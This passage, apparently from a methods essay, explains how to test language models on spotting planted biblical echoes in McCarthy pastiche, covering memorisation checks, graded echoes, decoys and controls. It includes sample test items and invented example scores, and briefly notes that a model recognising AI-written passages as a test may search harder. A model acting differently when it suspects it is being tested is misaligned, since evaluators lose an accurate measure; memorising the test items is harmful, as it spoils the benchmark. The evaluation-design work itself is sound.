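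The KJV has the same problem, but the tester can write imitation verses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides a precedent for checking memorisation. It gave models 150-word openings from two collections of student essays and compared their continuations with results on synthetic essays. None of the 22 combinations of model and collection showed signs of memorisation. Imitation verses need checking against the KJV, since their writer can easily reproduce a genuine verse by accident.

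Comparing model families works less well for the Bible, because the method relies on some of the models not having memorised the text, and every large model was presumably trained on many copies of the KJV. If they all complete a verse correctly, a tester following Anand's rule would mistake their shared memory for predictability. The comparison is more useful for rarer sources, although the *Beloved* result shows that models from different companies can memorise the same passages of those too.

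### Guessing the missing name

Another common test for novels is name cloze. The tester takes a passage that contains one character's name and no others, hides the name and asks the model to supply it. In an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody "feeling really anxious, was determined to go to her", and the answer is Elizabeth. When Chang, Cramer, Soni and Bamman introduced the task in 2023, they put human performance at 0%, because the passages gave readers too little information to work out the name.

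*Remember to Forget* (Zhang, Seminck and Amsili, 2024) suggests that a model can have some success with a book after training only on online excerpts. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo 7B, an earlier open model, at fourteen points during its training. Its score on *Pride and Prejudice* jumped near the end, when it was probably being trained on complete out-of-copyright books. On Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, which is still in copyright, it got a name right early on and improved without a similar jump. They suggest that it was learning from quotations scattered across the web.

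A model can also recognise the book and guess a main character, which would be correct for 29% of the English passages. ChatGPT seems to have done something like this with *The Silmarillion*. It answered "Aragorn" four times, always wrongly, and never answered "Melkor", which was correct for eight of the passages.

In a copyright dispute, it matters whether a model learned from excerpts, because the question may be whether a company trained it on the whole book. A planted-echo test only requires the model to have memorised the passage that the pastiche reworks, which it can do from an excerpt. Name cloze is still a poor fit, because many good sources for echoes, including Ecclesiastes 11:1, contain no names. Completion also tests the wording, which an echo preserves. Zhang and colleagues tried a ten-token completion test on ChatGPT, using a translated draft of an unpublished Chinese novel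 as the control. The draft scored 0.005, while the lowest-scoring of four published books scored 0.038.

### Measuring memory of the scholarship

A model can have memorised a verse word for word without having been trained on criticism of McCarthy's use of it, so memory of the scholarship needs its own test. The procedure below is based on reasoning, not a published study.

For a real passage, the tester names the novel and the location, without showing the text, and asks what biblical sources critics have found there. For the stopped clocks in *The Road*, the tester could ask about "the passage describing the catastrophe", because mentioning the clocks or the time 1:17 would give away too much. A model that has memorised the novel might recall the passage and work out the allusion for itself, so an answer is better evidence of scholarship recall if it also names a critic who really made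 the connection. The tester should ask the same question about passages with no known commentary, to see how often the model invents some.

The model may have memorised published criticism of the source, even though none exists for a new pastiche. To check, the tester can ask the model which writers have reworked the source verse and what scholars have said about them. The answers show how much existing interpretation the model could bring to the new passage.

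Where a model's training data is public, the tester can also search it. Anand used infini-gram, a tool that counts exact phrases in very large collections of text, to look for 15-word stretches of MATH-500 problems in OLMo 2's training data, and found them for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. A literary tester could search for sentences from Alter's chapter, or for "Revelation 1:17", and check whether the surrounding text mentions McCarthy.

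A search that finds nothing is much less informative. Students and reviewers may have paraphrased Alter in words that an exact search would miss, and the leading commercial developers don't publish their training data. Open collections are an incomplete substitute. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched two open web collections for book passages that models had reproduced, and could not find about 61% of them in either.

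### Why a negative result is weak evidence

A failed completion test doesn't show that a model never learned the text. Anand tested seven models, including one that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An earlier study had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek's version completed 2.6%. Anand suggests that it may have lost the ability to reproduce the problems while still benefiting from having seen them, but the audit doesn't prove this.

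Cooper and colleagues measured how much text a model has memorised, including text it rarely outputs. With an open-weight model, a tester can calculate the probability the model assigns to the true continuation, even if it never produces it. They counted parts of a book as memorised if the model gave them a higher probability than any original passage in a newer novel by the same author. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Commercial models also have filters like the one that blocked Gemini's answer about the grass and the flower, and a blocked answer doesn't show whether the model has memorised the text.

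Recognising a verse probably requires less memorisation than reciting it, so a model that fails a completion test may still spot an echo by source recognition. The tester can't credit the hit to cross-textual analysis just because the model couldn't recite the source. Similarly, a model that can't name a critic on request may still have absorbed the critic's reading.

### Memory varies from title to title

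Results for one text are a poor guide to results for similar texts. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 to write a 2,000-word story in Urdu for each of a series of titles. For twelve titles that belonged to existing stories, they had GPT-5.4 compare the models' stories with the originals.

All three models reproduced the complete plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", but none reproduced the plot of another fable, "The Fool Donkey". Adeeba and colleagues think this is because "The Fool Donkey" circulates in many versions, so no single plot stood out in the training data. For five classics of Urdu literature, the models' plots had almost no overlap with the originals. Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt" (1942), for example, uses a quilt as a metaphor for hidden lesbian desire, but Qwen wrote a story about an actual quilt.

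GPT-5.1's version of the English story "The Monkey's Paw" scored 0.90 for overlap in theme but only 0.29 for plot. Adeeba and colleagues take such results as a sign that a model was trained on summaries and criticism of a story but has not memorised the story. If so, a completion test on the story would not detect the knowledge a model needs to recall scholarship about it.

The prompt was for a story in a Pakistani setting and didn't include an instruction to retell the original, so some low scores may come from models that knew the original but made up a new story. Still, the contrast between the two fables is a good reason to test every source passage separately and to prefer sources with one standard wording, such as the KJV, over proverbs and folk tales that exist in many forms.

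### Three sources for a McCarthy pastiche

A tester could extend Cameron's experiment with sources at three levels of familiarity. The following suggestions are based on reasoning, and the tester would need to check them on each model.

The famous source could be Ecclesiastes 11:1, about the bread on the waters. It has only 14 words, too few to split into a prompt and a continuation. The tester can instead show the model the verse before it, in which a bird reports a curse against the king, and compare the model's continuation with 11:1 and 11:2, which together have 34 words. The verse about the bird doesn't hint at what follows, so a correct continuation would be good evidence of memory.

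2 Chronicles 11:14 is a good candidate for the obscure passage from a famous book. It describes people leaving their land, which would suit a McCarthy landscape, and it lies outside the five biblical books he uses most. There is some evidence that models have memorised it. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed when asked for this verse in *results with responses*, an online record of Bible recall tests.

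The little-read source could be a paragraph from the middle of Ann Radcliffe's Gothic novel *The Mysteries of Udolpho* (1794), which Zhang and colleagues chose because it is out of copyright and has few mentions online. The tester should avoid the opening and the best-known scenes, which people are more likely to quote, and pick a paragraph without character names that would identify the book. Completion tests on several such paragraphs, alongside new ones in Radcliffe's style, would show whether the model has memorised any of the wording. Comparing model families is worthwhile because some may have memorised much more of the novel than others.

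Before planting anything, the tester should show each model the three originals and ask for their sources. If a model can't identify the Radcliffe paragraph, the tester should exclude its answers on that echo from the main score, because a miss could just mean that the model doesn't know the book. If the model can identify the paragraph but not continue it, the paragraph is especially useful, because the model knows the source without obviously having memorised it.

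## Writing the pastiche and planting the echo

Once the tester has a source that the model knows, the writing can begin. Cameron gives little detail about how a model wrote his synthetic passages, so the procedure below rests mostly on reasoning:

1. Pick a source passage that has passed the memory checks and contains an image or claim worth changing.
2. Choose the change, such as new grammar, a reversed meaning or new words for the same image.
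3. Write the surrounding prose in the author's style.
4. Record the intended answer before any model sees the passage.
5. Check that the passage is new.
6. Ask a reader to confirm that the echo is there.

The choice of change largely determines how overt the echo is, and so how hard it is to find.

### One verse at four levels

2 Samuel 14:14 would suit a McCarthy pastiche. In it, a woman pleads with King David to let his son Absalom come home from exile. "For we must needs die," she says, "and are as water spilt on the ground, which cannot be gathered up again." She adds that God still finds ways to bring back the banished. This verse is much less familiar than the one about bread on the waters. Its length is 38 words, so showing a model the first 60% leaves 15 for a completion test.

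Suppose the scene is a burial in the desert:

> They piled what rocks there were on the grave and sat down in the shade of the mule. [Echo goes here.] The boy looked at the mule. It had shut its eyes.

The table gives four echoes that could fill the gap. The missing apostrophes are a habit of McCarthy's.

| Level | Echo | Word overlap with the verse |
|---|---|---|
| Near-quotation | We must needs die, the old man said. We are as water spilt on the ground and cannot be gathered up again. | 0.44 |
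| Altered syntax | You cant gather it up again, the old man said. Water on the ground. Nor a man neither, once he's spilt. | 0.17 |
| Inverted meaning | The old man spread his shirt on the ground where the water had spilt and gathered it up again and wrung it back into the pail. There, he said. Dont nobody need to die. | 0.23 |
| Image only | The canteen had tipped over and the sand had drunk it. The old man laid a hand on the dark place. That's your brother, he said. There's no wringing it back out. | 0.07 |

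Word overlap here is the number of distinct words the echo and the verse share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Kovács and colleagues used the same measure to sort Blixen's biblical references, after reducing the Danish words to their stems. They classed references scoring below 0.1 as allusions, those scoring 0.3 or more as quotations, and those in between as paraphrases. By those cut-offs, the near-quotation counts as a quotation, the image-only version as an allusion, and the other two as paraphrases.

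The inverted version contradicts the verse, because the water goes back in the pail and the old man decides that nobody has to die. Yet it shares more words with the verse than the version with altered syntax does. Reversing the meaning doesn't necessarily make an echo less overt, so the tester should record inversion and overtness separately. A model could identify the verse from "water", "spilt" and "gathered" alone, but a correct explanation of the echo would have to include the fact that the old man is denying what the woman told David.

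The image-only version shares only the words "the", "and", "on" and "he" with the verse. A model can't identify the verse from those, so a correct answer is better evidence that it compared the images. But that answer is also harder to defend as the right one, because a reader might think of Psalm 22:14, "I am poured out like water", or of no source at all.

### Hays's tests and the volume of an echo

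An obvious echo can score very low on word overlap. Blixen's phrase "Behemoth og Leviatan" refers to a ten-verse passage in Job about two monsters. Three words can't overlap much with ten verses, but anyone who knows Job will recognise the names.

Richard Hays's *Echoes of Scripture in the Letters of Paul* (1989) offers a fuller method, with seven tests for deciding whether Paul is echoing a passage of scripture. One test, volume, is close to overtness. Volume depends mainly on how many words and sentence patterns the two texts share, but also on how prominent the source passage is and how much emphasis the later text gives the echo.

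A tester can grade the loudness of a planted echo by its word overlap with the source, how well known the source is, and where the echo falls in the scene. At the same word overlap, an echo of Ecclesiastes 11:1 would be louder than one of 2 Samuel 14:14, because more people know the verse. In the burial scene, the echo is also loud because it is the first thing that happens after the characters finish the grave. The same words would be quieter in the middle of a long description of the camp.

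Hays's other six tests apply less directly, since the tester already knows that the echo is deliberate:

- **Availability** asks whether the author and the first readers could have known the source. For a model, the memory checks answer this.
- **Recurrence** asks whether the author uses the same source elsewhere. A planted echo doesn't need to pass.
- **Thematic coherence** asks whether the echo fits what the author is saying. This is worth checking, because a verse dropped into an unrelated scene stands out.
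- **Historical plausibility** asks whether the author could have intended the effect and readers of the time could have understood it. The tester can ignore this one.
- **History of interpretation** asks whether other readers have heard the echo. A new pastiche has to fail this test.
- **Satisfaction** asks whether the proposed echo makes good sense of the passage. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to explain beyond naming the verse.

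The Latinists who worked with Schelb and colleagues also gave more weight to matches involving rare words, and they looked up each shared phrase in a large database of Latin texts to see how common it was. This led them to reject stock phrases such as *puncto temporis* ("in a moment"). For the KJV, a tester could search the Bible and a large collection of English fiction in the same way. "Water spilt on the ground" is much more distinctive than "on the ground", which is too common to identify any verse.

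### How search programs do at each level

Besides word matching, Kovács and colleagues tested encoders on Blixen's references. An encoder is a language model that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists even if they use different words. This table shows how often each method ranked the right verse in its top ten:

| Method | Quotations | Paraphrases | Allusions |
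|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 100% | 57% | 11% |
| Best encoder without extra training | 81% | 54% | 16.5% |
| Danish encoder trained on other references in Blixen | 85% | 69% | 34% |

Unlike word matching, the encoders don't depend on shared words, but they too did far worse on allusions than on quotations. Training made a large difference to some references. The Danish encoder ranked the opening verse of the Behemoth and Leviathan passage 430th before training, and ranked a verse from that passage first afterwards.

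Schelb and colleagues found a similar gap in Latin. Their best word-matching program, searching about 90,000 passages, ranked the correct passage in its top ten for 68% of verbatim references and 12% of allusions. They concluded that short parallels, which share only two or three words, remain difficult. For one of their other programs, the number of shared words predicted fairly well whether it would recognise a verbatim reference, but did not predict whether it would recognise an allusion. Image-only echoes may therefore differ widely in difficulty for reasons that a word count doesn't capture, so a tester should write several.

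All these results come from search and encoder models, which choose from a fixed collection of passages. A chat model has to recall the verse without seeing it, but it can also reason about what an image means, so these results can't predict its score at each level. They are still a good reason to test every level, because a perfect score on near-quotations alone wouldn't show where the model starts to fail. Cameron's experiment couldn't show this either, because his models found all four planted echoes.

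### Planted borrowings in earlier research

Plagiarism-detection researchers have been planting borrowings for much longer. PAN, a series of competitions for text-analysis software, ran its main plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015. *An Evaluation Framework for Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Stein and colleagues, 2010) describes a collection with 64,558 artificial cases of plagiarism and 4,000 simulated ones. A program called a "random plagiarist" inserted the artificial cases, according to the collection's official description, *PAN Plagiarism Corpus 2010 (PAN-PC-10)* (2010). People hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the simulated ones.

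The competition organisers also varied how heavily they disguised the borrowing. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) describes the methods used in the 2013 test set. Some passages were verbatim copies. For others, the organisers replaced words at random with synonyms, translated sentences into another language and back, or had a program summarise the source. *STEREO* (2021), a study of text reuse in scientific papers, reports that one detection method found 90% of the undisguised borrowing in this set, but only 11% after random changes, 16% after translation and 10% after summarising.

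PAN revived the task in 2025, using language models to produce the plagiarised text. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) took paragraphs from one scientific paper, had one of three models reword them and put the results into a similar paper. In the simplest prompt, they asked only for a paraphrase. In the second, they asked for new sentence structures and as little shared wording as possible. In the third, they also gave the model the preceding paragraph so that the new one would fit. Almost every detector found the largest share of the borrowed text when the simplest prompt was used, and every detector found the smallest share with the third.

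These competitions are a precedent for planting borrowings at graded levels of disguise, but detecting plagiarism differs from detecting a literary echo. A plagiarist takes a whole paragraph of content and tries to hide the borrowing, while a novelist may take six words, change what they mean and hope that somebody notices. PAN also gave its detectors the source document in 2013 and 2025.

In *Machine-assisted quantitizing designs*, Karjus (2023) had GPT-4 write 100 short paragraphs of pseudohistory as test data for tracing an idea. Half of them claimed that Russians are descended from the Huns. GPT-4 then disguised the paragraphs by rephrasing the claim, adding errors like those in scanned text, translating the paragraphs into Russian, or combining these changes. When Karjus asked GPT-4 whether each paragraph made the claim, it was right about all 100 in most conditions.

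This was easier than finding a planted echo, because the prompt gave GPT-4 the claim to look for. GPT-4 had also written the paragraphs it was judging. For a similar set of invented interviews in the same paper, Karjus argues that this has no bearing on accuracy, and that GPT-4 did well because the opinions were clear and easy to infer. That may be true of plain statements of opinion, but a model planting a literary echo also selects which words of the source to keep, and a related model may recognise those same words most easily.

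GPT-4's only failure came from a mistake in the test data. A paragraph that was supposed to contain the claim instead contained a complaint about people "insinuating that Russians are not descendants of the Huns". Someone reading the paragraphs before the test could have caught this. In a literary test, the same sentence would be a valid echo with its meaning reversed, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether a reversal counts.

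### Finishing and checking the passage

The surrounding prose can make an echo harder to find. Schelb and colleagues describe a passage by St Jerome that opens with the Socratic *nosce te* ("know yourself") and then turns to simplicity of style. One of their encoders missed the allusion because it summarised the whole passage at once and lost those two words. To compare levels of overtness, a tester should therefore keep the surrounding prose the same, as in the burial scene, and make the echoes about the same length. No model should see two versions of a scene in one conversation, because the overt version would reveal the echo in the subtle one.

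The tester should record the intended answer with the verse, the words that survive, what has changed and the effect of the change. The record should also list other acceptable sources, since similar passages often appear in more than one place in the Bible. Blixen's editor traced "the worm that never dies" to both Isaiah and Mark, and 23 of the 161 notes that Kovács and colleagues used gave more than one separate source. The tester has to decide in advance whether Psalm 22:14 counts as an acceptable source for the image-only echo in the burial scene.

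The record should also name the translation. Kovács and colleagues give the example of a Danish hymn that echoes the soldiers' mocking greeting to Jesus, "Hil dig, jødekonge" ("Hail, King of the Jews"). A trial version of a new Danish Bible has "Længe leve jødernes konge" ("Long live the King of the Jews") instead, which removes the verbal link.

To check that the passage is new, the tester can search the web for its distinctive phrases and compare it with the author's books. This matters most when a model wrote the passage, because a model asked for McCarthy's style may reproduce one of his sentences. The tester can also run a word-matching search of the whole KJV, which may miss subtle echoes but is good at catching biblical phrases that the writer included by accident. It's safer not to run these checks through a chatbot whose provider may train on conversations.

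The reader who confirms the echo should know the source well. The tester can first give them the passage without saying which verse it echoes. If they name the verse, the echo is clear. If they don't, they may not remember 2 Samuel, so the tester can show them the verse, have them reread the passage, and ask whether it reworks the verse. The reader should also see passages without an echo, so that "yes" isn't always the right answer.

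Even experts can struggle to identify an allusion and its boundaries. Manjavacas, Long and Kestemont (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Automated Detection of Allusive Text Reuse*, studied biblical allusions in the sermons of the medieval monk Bernard of Clairvaux. They gave proficient readers of medieval Latin a verse and a word from the allusion, and asked them to mark the shortest stretch of text that most strongly recalled the verse. Agreement among three readers on a sample of 60 allusions was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also dropped 147 of 876 allusions because the readers doubted that the allusions existed or couldn't decide where they began and ended.

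The tester should also drop doubtful planted echoes, even though they know what the writer intended. If a careful reader who has seen the verse can't recognise it in the passage, a model's failure to name it isn't a mistake. The low agreement is also a reason to score models on whether they name the verse, not on whether they mark the exact words. Dropping doubtful items will remove more image-only echoes than near-quotations, so the tester should write extra image-only echoes.

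### Choosing a writer

A model can write dozens of passages in a few minutes, and some evidence suggests they are good enough. In *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, Dinu, Florescu and Dinu (2025) had models continue a novel that the Romanian author Mateiu Caragiale left unfinished. They used statistics and close reading to compare these versions with a continuation by Radu Albala. The models' pastiches were fairly good but didn't match Albala's. A test passage should be easier, because it only has to keep up the style for a few sentences.

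In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested imitation on a much smaller scale. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written each comment. Among the 166 users it rated as familiar and had already recognised from real comments, it named the imitated user for 45%. It named none of the 149 users it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The imitations might not have fooled a human reader, but McCarthy is probably far more familiar to a model than any Reddit user. In Cameron's experiment, all three models remarked on the McCarthy-like style of the passages without an echo.

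The main risk is letting the model choose what to plant. A model asked for a biblical echo in McCarthy's style may well pick a famous verse and keep its best-known phrase, so the planted echoes would be near-quotations. The tester should specify the verse and how overt the echo should be, then check that the model followed the instructions. Mistral 7B, the smallest model that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used, often added explanations, invented facts or got stuck repeating itself.

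A human writer can make subtler choices, such as which single word of the verse to keep. But good pastiche takes skill and time, and a writer who knows McCarthy well probably knows the criticism too. They might reproduce an echo that critics have already discussed, such as the breath of God in *The Road*, and a model could then identify it by recalling the scholarship. Giving the writer a verse that McCarthy isn't known to have used reduces this risk.

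A third option is for a person and a model to share the work. It may matter which of them writes the first draft. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human writing with text from eight models. A few features, mainly the variety and unpredictability of the words, consistently identified what the models had written. When a model only edited human writing, these features were much less effective at telling the result from unedited human text. This suggests having a person write the passage and a model adjust the style. These results don't show how much of a model's footprint survives when a person edits its draft.

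Leading models may still notice the editing. Desai and colleagues gave models human texts that another model had written up, rewritten or polished, and the best ones identified the prose as AI-written about 80% of the time. Some of those texts were heavily rewritten, so the rate for light edits could be lower.

### Recognising a passage as AI-written

If a model wrote the whole passage, the model being tested can probably detect that. Desai and colleagues gave leading models one text at a time, with no tools or examples, and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, a program trained for the purpose. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

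These models can also often tell which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. They did much worse on the other eight companies, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. Models rarely named the exact version.

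None of these tests used McCarthy pastiche, and the results could differ there for two reasons. First, planted-echo passages are usually short, while the documents in the main detection test averaged about 750 words, and earlier research found that AI writing is harder to detect in short texts. Second, the models associated Claude's stories with clauses strung together by repeated "and", and GPT's with clipped, sparse dialogue, both of which are also hallmarks of McCarthy's style. A model might therefore mistake the "and"s in a pastiche for a sign of Claude, or overlook a real sign of AI because it fits the imitation.

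If the model does recognise the passage as artificial, its score on the synthetic items could rise without it being any better at reading McCarthy. An AI-written imitation of McCarthy, together with a question about allusions, looks like a test, so the model may search harder than it would in a real novel, or guess a source because it assumes that somebody planted one. This is an inference, since no experiment seems to have measured the effect on planted echoes.

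It also makes comparisons between real and synthetic passages harder to interpret. All of Cameron's real passages were by a human and all his synthetic ones were by a model, so the higher score on the synthetic items could partly reflect who wrote them, as well as how overt their echoes were. Suspicion alone didn't make the models invent sources for the passages without an echo, which is somewhat reassuring, but it could still have made them look more carefully.

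The problem is probably larger now than when Cameron ran his test with GPT-5. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that the slightly later GPT-5.2 correctly judged who had written the prose 75% of the time, and Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

A model might also find echoes more easily when a related model planted them, because the two learned from similar data and may favour the same phrases. But in plagiarism detection at PAN in 2025, a detector based on Llama was worse at finding paraphrases by Llama than those by other models. That detector compared numerical summaries of paragraphs, so a chat model could behave differently. The tester could check for this effect by using models from at least two companies to plant the echoes.

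Using some human-written passages is the most direct way to separate the effect of the echo from the effect of AI authorship. The tester could have people write half of the passages with an echo and half of those without, using the same verses and levels of overtness as in the AI-written ones. If the tested model does equally well on the human and AI passages, recognising AI prose probably isn't helping it much. If it does worse on the human passages, the tester should first check that readers find their echoes equally clear, since the human writers may have been subtler.

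The people who write the pastiche should also invent the scenes themselves. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly judged the prose of all these stories to be human, but it also identified the ideas as a model's in 98% of them. In one, about a lantern and a firefly, it recognised the ideas as a model's mainly from stock choices and a moral stated at the end.

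A tester who can't find human writers can instead ask each model, in a separate conversation after the test, whether a person or an AI wrote each passage. If the model found echoes no more often in the passages it labelled AI-written than in those it labelled human-written, there is less reason to worry that recognising AI writing helped it find them. This is weaker evidence than testing with human-written passages, because the passages labelled human-written may differ in other ways, for example by being shorter or having subtler echoes.

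## Control passages and control prompts

A model that names the right verse for most of the planted echoes may also report biblical sources where there are none. The planted passages can't reveal this, because they all have a biblical source. The tester also needs passages without one, and a question that doesn't hint at the right answer. The designs below rest on reasoning, except where they draw on a named study.

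### How readily models over-read

In *Investigating Expert-in-the-Loop LLM Discourse Patterns for Ancient Intertextual Analysis*, Umphrey, Roberts and Roberts (2024) gave an early Claude Opus model pairs of passages in New Testament Greek and asked it to identify potential quotations, allusions and other forms of dependence. One pair was meant to mislead the model. Matthew 7 includes a man who builds his house on rock, and 1 Peter 2:4–8 calls Christ a living stone, but 1 Peter takes its stone imagery from Isaiah and the Psalms, which it quotes. Claude reported that 1 Peter drew on Matthew, citing the building imagery, the words for rock and stumbling, and a theme of "two ways". The researchers thought the case looked convincing.

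In another test, the model listed references to Abraham as a link to a parable in Luke that never mentions him. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, since it began "I am looking for intertextualities".

Werner and Reiter tested the effect of the prompt. They took 20 passages from *Mrs. Dalloway* and paired each with the most similar and the least similar passage of the *Odyssey*, as measured by an encoder. GPT-4o analysed all 40 pairs twice, once with a prompt that explained the general types of literary borrowing and once with a prompt that also included what scholars have written about Woolf's methods, including her "secret founts of pleasure", references that she didn't expect readers to notice.

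| | General prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| References found in the 20 most similar pairs | 2 | 11 |
| References found in the 20 least similar pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Average rating of the evidence, out of 5 | 3.11 | 3.15 |

The expert prompt made GPT-4o far more likely to report a reference, but its evidence hardly improved. In at least 24 of the 40 expert analyses, it reported a classical transformation but then concluded that there was no reference. Telling a model to expect references that nobody is meant to notice gives it little reason to rule one out. Werner and Reiter had no list of correct answers, so some of the ten extra references may be real. Testing passages with known answers would have shown how many were.

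Newer models may be more careful, but they can still overrate connections. In two cases where Cameron's pipeline had paired a McCarthy passage with the wrong part of the KJV, the model still rated the connection as moderate. Audsley (2026), in *"aSimMatrix" Dimensions*, compared several encoders with an editor's judgements of 41 parallels in Byron's *Don Juan* and found that the encoders, too, tended to overestimate the similarity.

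### Null passages and decoys

In the burial scene with the mule, the old man's remark about spilt water fills a gap. The tester can make three of the controls by filling that gap with something else:

| Control | Words in the gap | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Null | The old man pulled off his boots and shook the dust out of them and put them back on. | Any source |
| Decoy | And the old man took up the shovel, and the handle thereof was split, and he bound it about with wire and laid it by the mule. | A particular verse |
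| Swapped source | Folks cant die in this country, the old man said, except when the river's pretty nigh out. | A Bible verse |

A null passage, a pastiche with no planted echo, tests for author association. If the versions with and without the echo use the same scene, details such as the grave and the mule can't explain a difference in the answers. The scene should also include details that could lead a model to report an echo that isn't there, which makes a grave in the desert a harder test than Cameron's truck on a gravel road.

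A decoy sounds like the KJV but doesn't rework any particular verse. It catches a model that treats "thereof" and a string of "and"s as evidence of a source. The tester should count a false positive only if the model names a verse, because a model that says the sentence imitates the King James style is right. Decoys are hard to write because a writer imitating biblical phrasing can easily echo a biblical story by accident. A mule that refuses to go any further would not work, for example, since Balaam's ass does the same in Numbers 22.

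The closest published equivalent is *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025), which took 200 puns, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", and removed the pun from each in four ways. "Dragon" became "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, correctly rejected only 33% of the versions with a similar-sounding phrase like "brag gone". Its best result was 59%, on versions like "prolong". All the models correctly rejected about 80% or more of a set of random sentences, so a test that used only those would have suggested that the models rarely see puns that aren't there.

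Stock phrasing also misled the models. In an existing test set, 171 of the 173 examples with patterns such as "Old bankers never die, they just..." were puns, so a model could do well by recognising the pattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo wrote a new set in which only half of the sentences with each pattern were puns. GPT-4o's precision, the share of its claimed puns that were real, fell from about 98% to 80%. These models are now old, and the tests used puns rather than verse, but the results are a good reason to include decoys as well as plain null passages.

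### When a null passage has an echo after all

The null passage in the table is flawed because a reader could reasonably connect it to Matthew 10:14, where Jesus tells his disciples to "shake off the dust of your feet" when they leave a town that rejects them. On that reading, the old man is cursing the place where he has just buried someone. If a model names Matthew, the tester would record a false positive for what may be a perceptive answer.

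Accidental parallels are hard to avoid. Cameron quotes Tennyson's remark that nobody can write a passage without a parallel "somewhere in the literature of the world". The risk is greater in a McCarthy pastiche, since imitating him partly means imitating the King James Version. GPT-5 tentatively suggested Ecclesiastes for one of Cameron's null passages and may have been responding to a real parallel, but nobody can check without the passage.

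Shared words alone don't make a parallel meaningful. Schelb and colleagues describe a passage in which St Jerome writes *omnia timeo* ("I fear everything") and credits "the pagan poet". He means a line of Virgil, but one of their models matched the phrase to a passage of Cicero that shares more of its wording.

Independent readers can screen for unintended parallels before the test:

1. Recruit three people who know the KJV well and didn't write any of the passages.
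2. Give each of them the null passages and decoys, mixed with passages that contain an echo, and ask them to name any source they notice.
3. If one reader names a verse for a null passage or decoy, show the verse to the other two and ask whether the passage reworks it.
4. If either agrees, rewrite the passage and screen it again.

Replacing the boots with "The old man took off his hat and looked into it and put it back on" should solve the problem in the burial scene. Three readers can still miss an echo, so the tester also needs a rule for verses that only the models find. The readers could judge each suggested verse without seeing the model's explanation, because a model can argue well for a false connection, as Claude did for 1 Peter. If the readers accept the verse, the tester should remove the passage from every model's score and report the results with and without it.

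### Plain prose and unexpected sources

Null passages keep the author's style and remove the echo. The opposite control keeps the echo and removes the style:

> They covered the grave with stones and sat down next to the mule, where there was some shade. "You can't gather it up again," said Martin. "Water on the ground. It's the same with a man once he's spilt." His nephew checked his phone, but there was no signal.

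Nothing in this passage suggests McCarthy, so a model that names 2 Samuel 14:14 has not identified it by association with the author. If the model finds the echo in the McCarthy version but not in this one, it probably relied on the style.

That conclusion needs some care, because McCarthy's style and the echo overlap, so removing the style can remove part of the echo. Frye (2019), in *The Judeo-Christian Tradition*, traces McCarthy's archaic vocabulary, cadence and above all strings of simply joined clauses to the King James Bible. The plain version above keeps "gather it up again", "water on the ground" and "spilt", but loses the old-fashioned "Nor a man neither". The tester should list the words and syntax that belong to the echo before rewriting the rest, then ask a reader to confirm that the echo is still there.

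Another way to test author association is to swap the source. In the table's third example, the old man reworks a line from Dickens's *David Copperfield*, where Mr Peggotty says that people on the coast can't die until the tide is nearly out. A model that recognises the words will name Dickens, while one that relies on McCarthy's reputation will look for a Bible verse about death and water.

The new source has to pass the same memory checks as the old one, and the echo should be about as overt. The source should also be unexpected for the author, which is harder to arrange with McCarthy because he read widely. Cameron points out that a group of men in *Suttree* agree that "the day of his death was a cold one", a joke on W. H. Auden's elegy for Yeats. Auden would therefore be less suitable than Dickens.

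### Separating style from echo

The tester can combine null passages and plain prose in a two-by-two design. Each scene appears in four versions: in McCarthy's style or plain prose, and with or without the echo. The score for each version is the percentage of answers that name a biblical source, right or wrong, because a model can do that in all four. The numbers here are invented:

| | With echo | Without echo | Effect of the echo |
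|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's style | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Plain prose | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| **Effect of the style** | 30 points | 10 points | |

- The average effect of the echo is (70 + 50) ÷ 2 = 60 points.
- The average effect of the style is (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 points.
- The interaction is 70 − 50 = 20 points. It measures how much more the echo matters in McCarthy's style than in plain prose. Comparing the effects of the style gives the same answer, 30 − 10 = 20.

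This model mostly responds to the echo. The style alone adds 10 points, because the model associates the imitated author with the KJV even when the passage contains no echo. When there is an echo, the style adds 30 points, perhaps because that association helps the model recognise the words. The plain versions might also have lost part of the echo, which would produce the same pattern.

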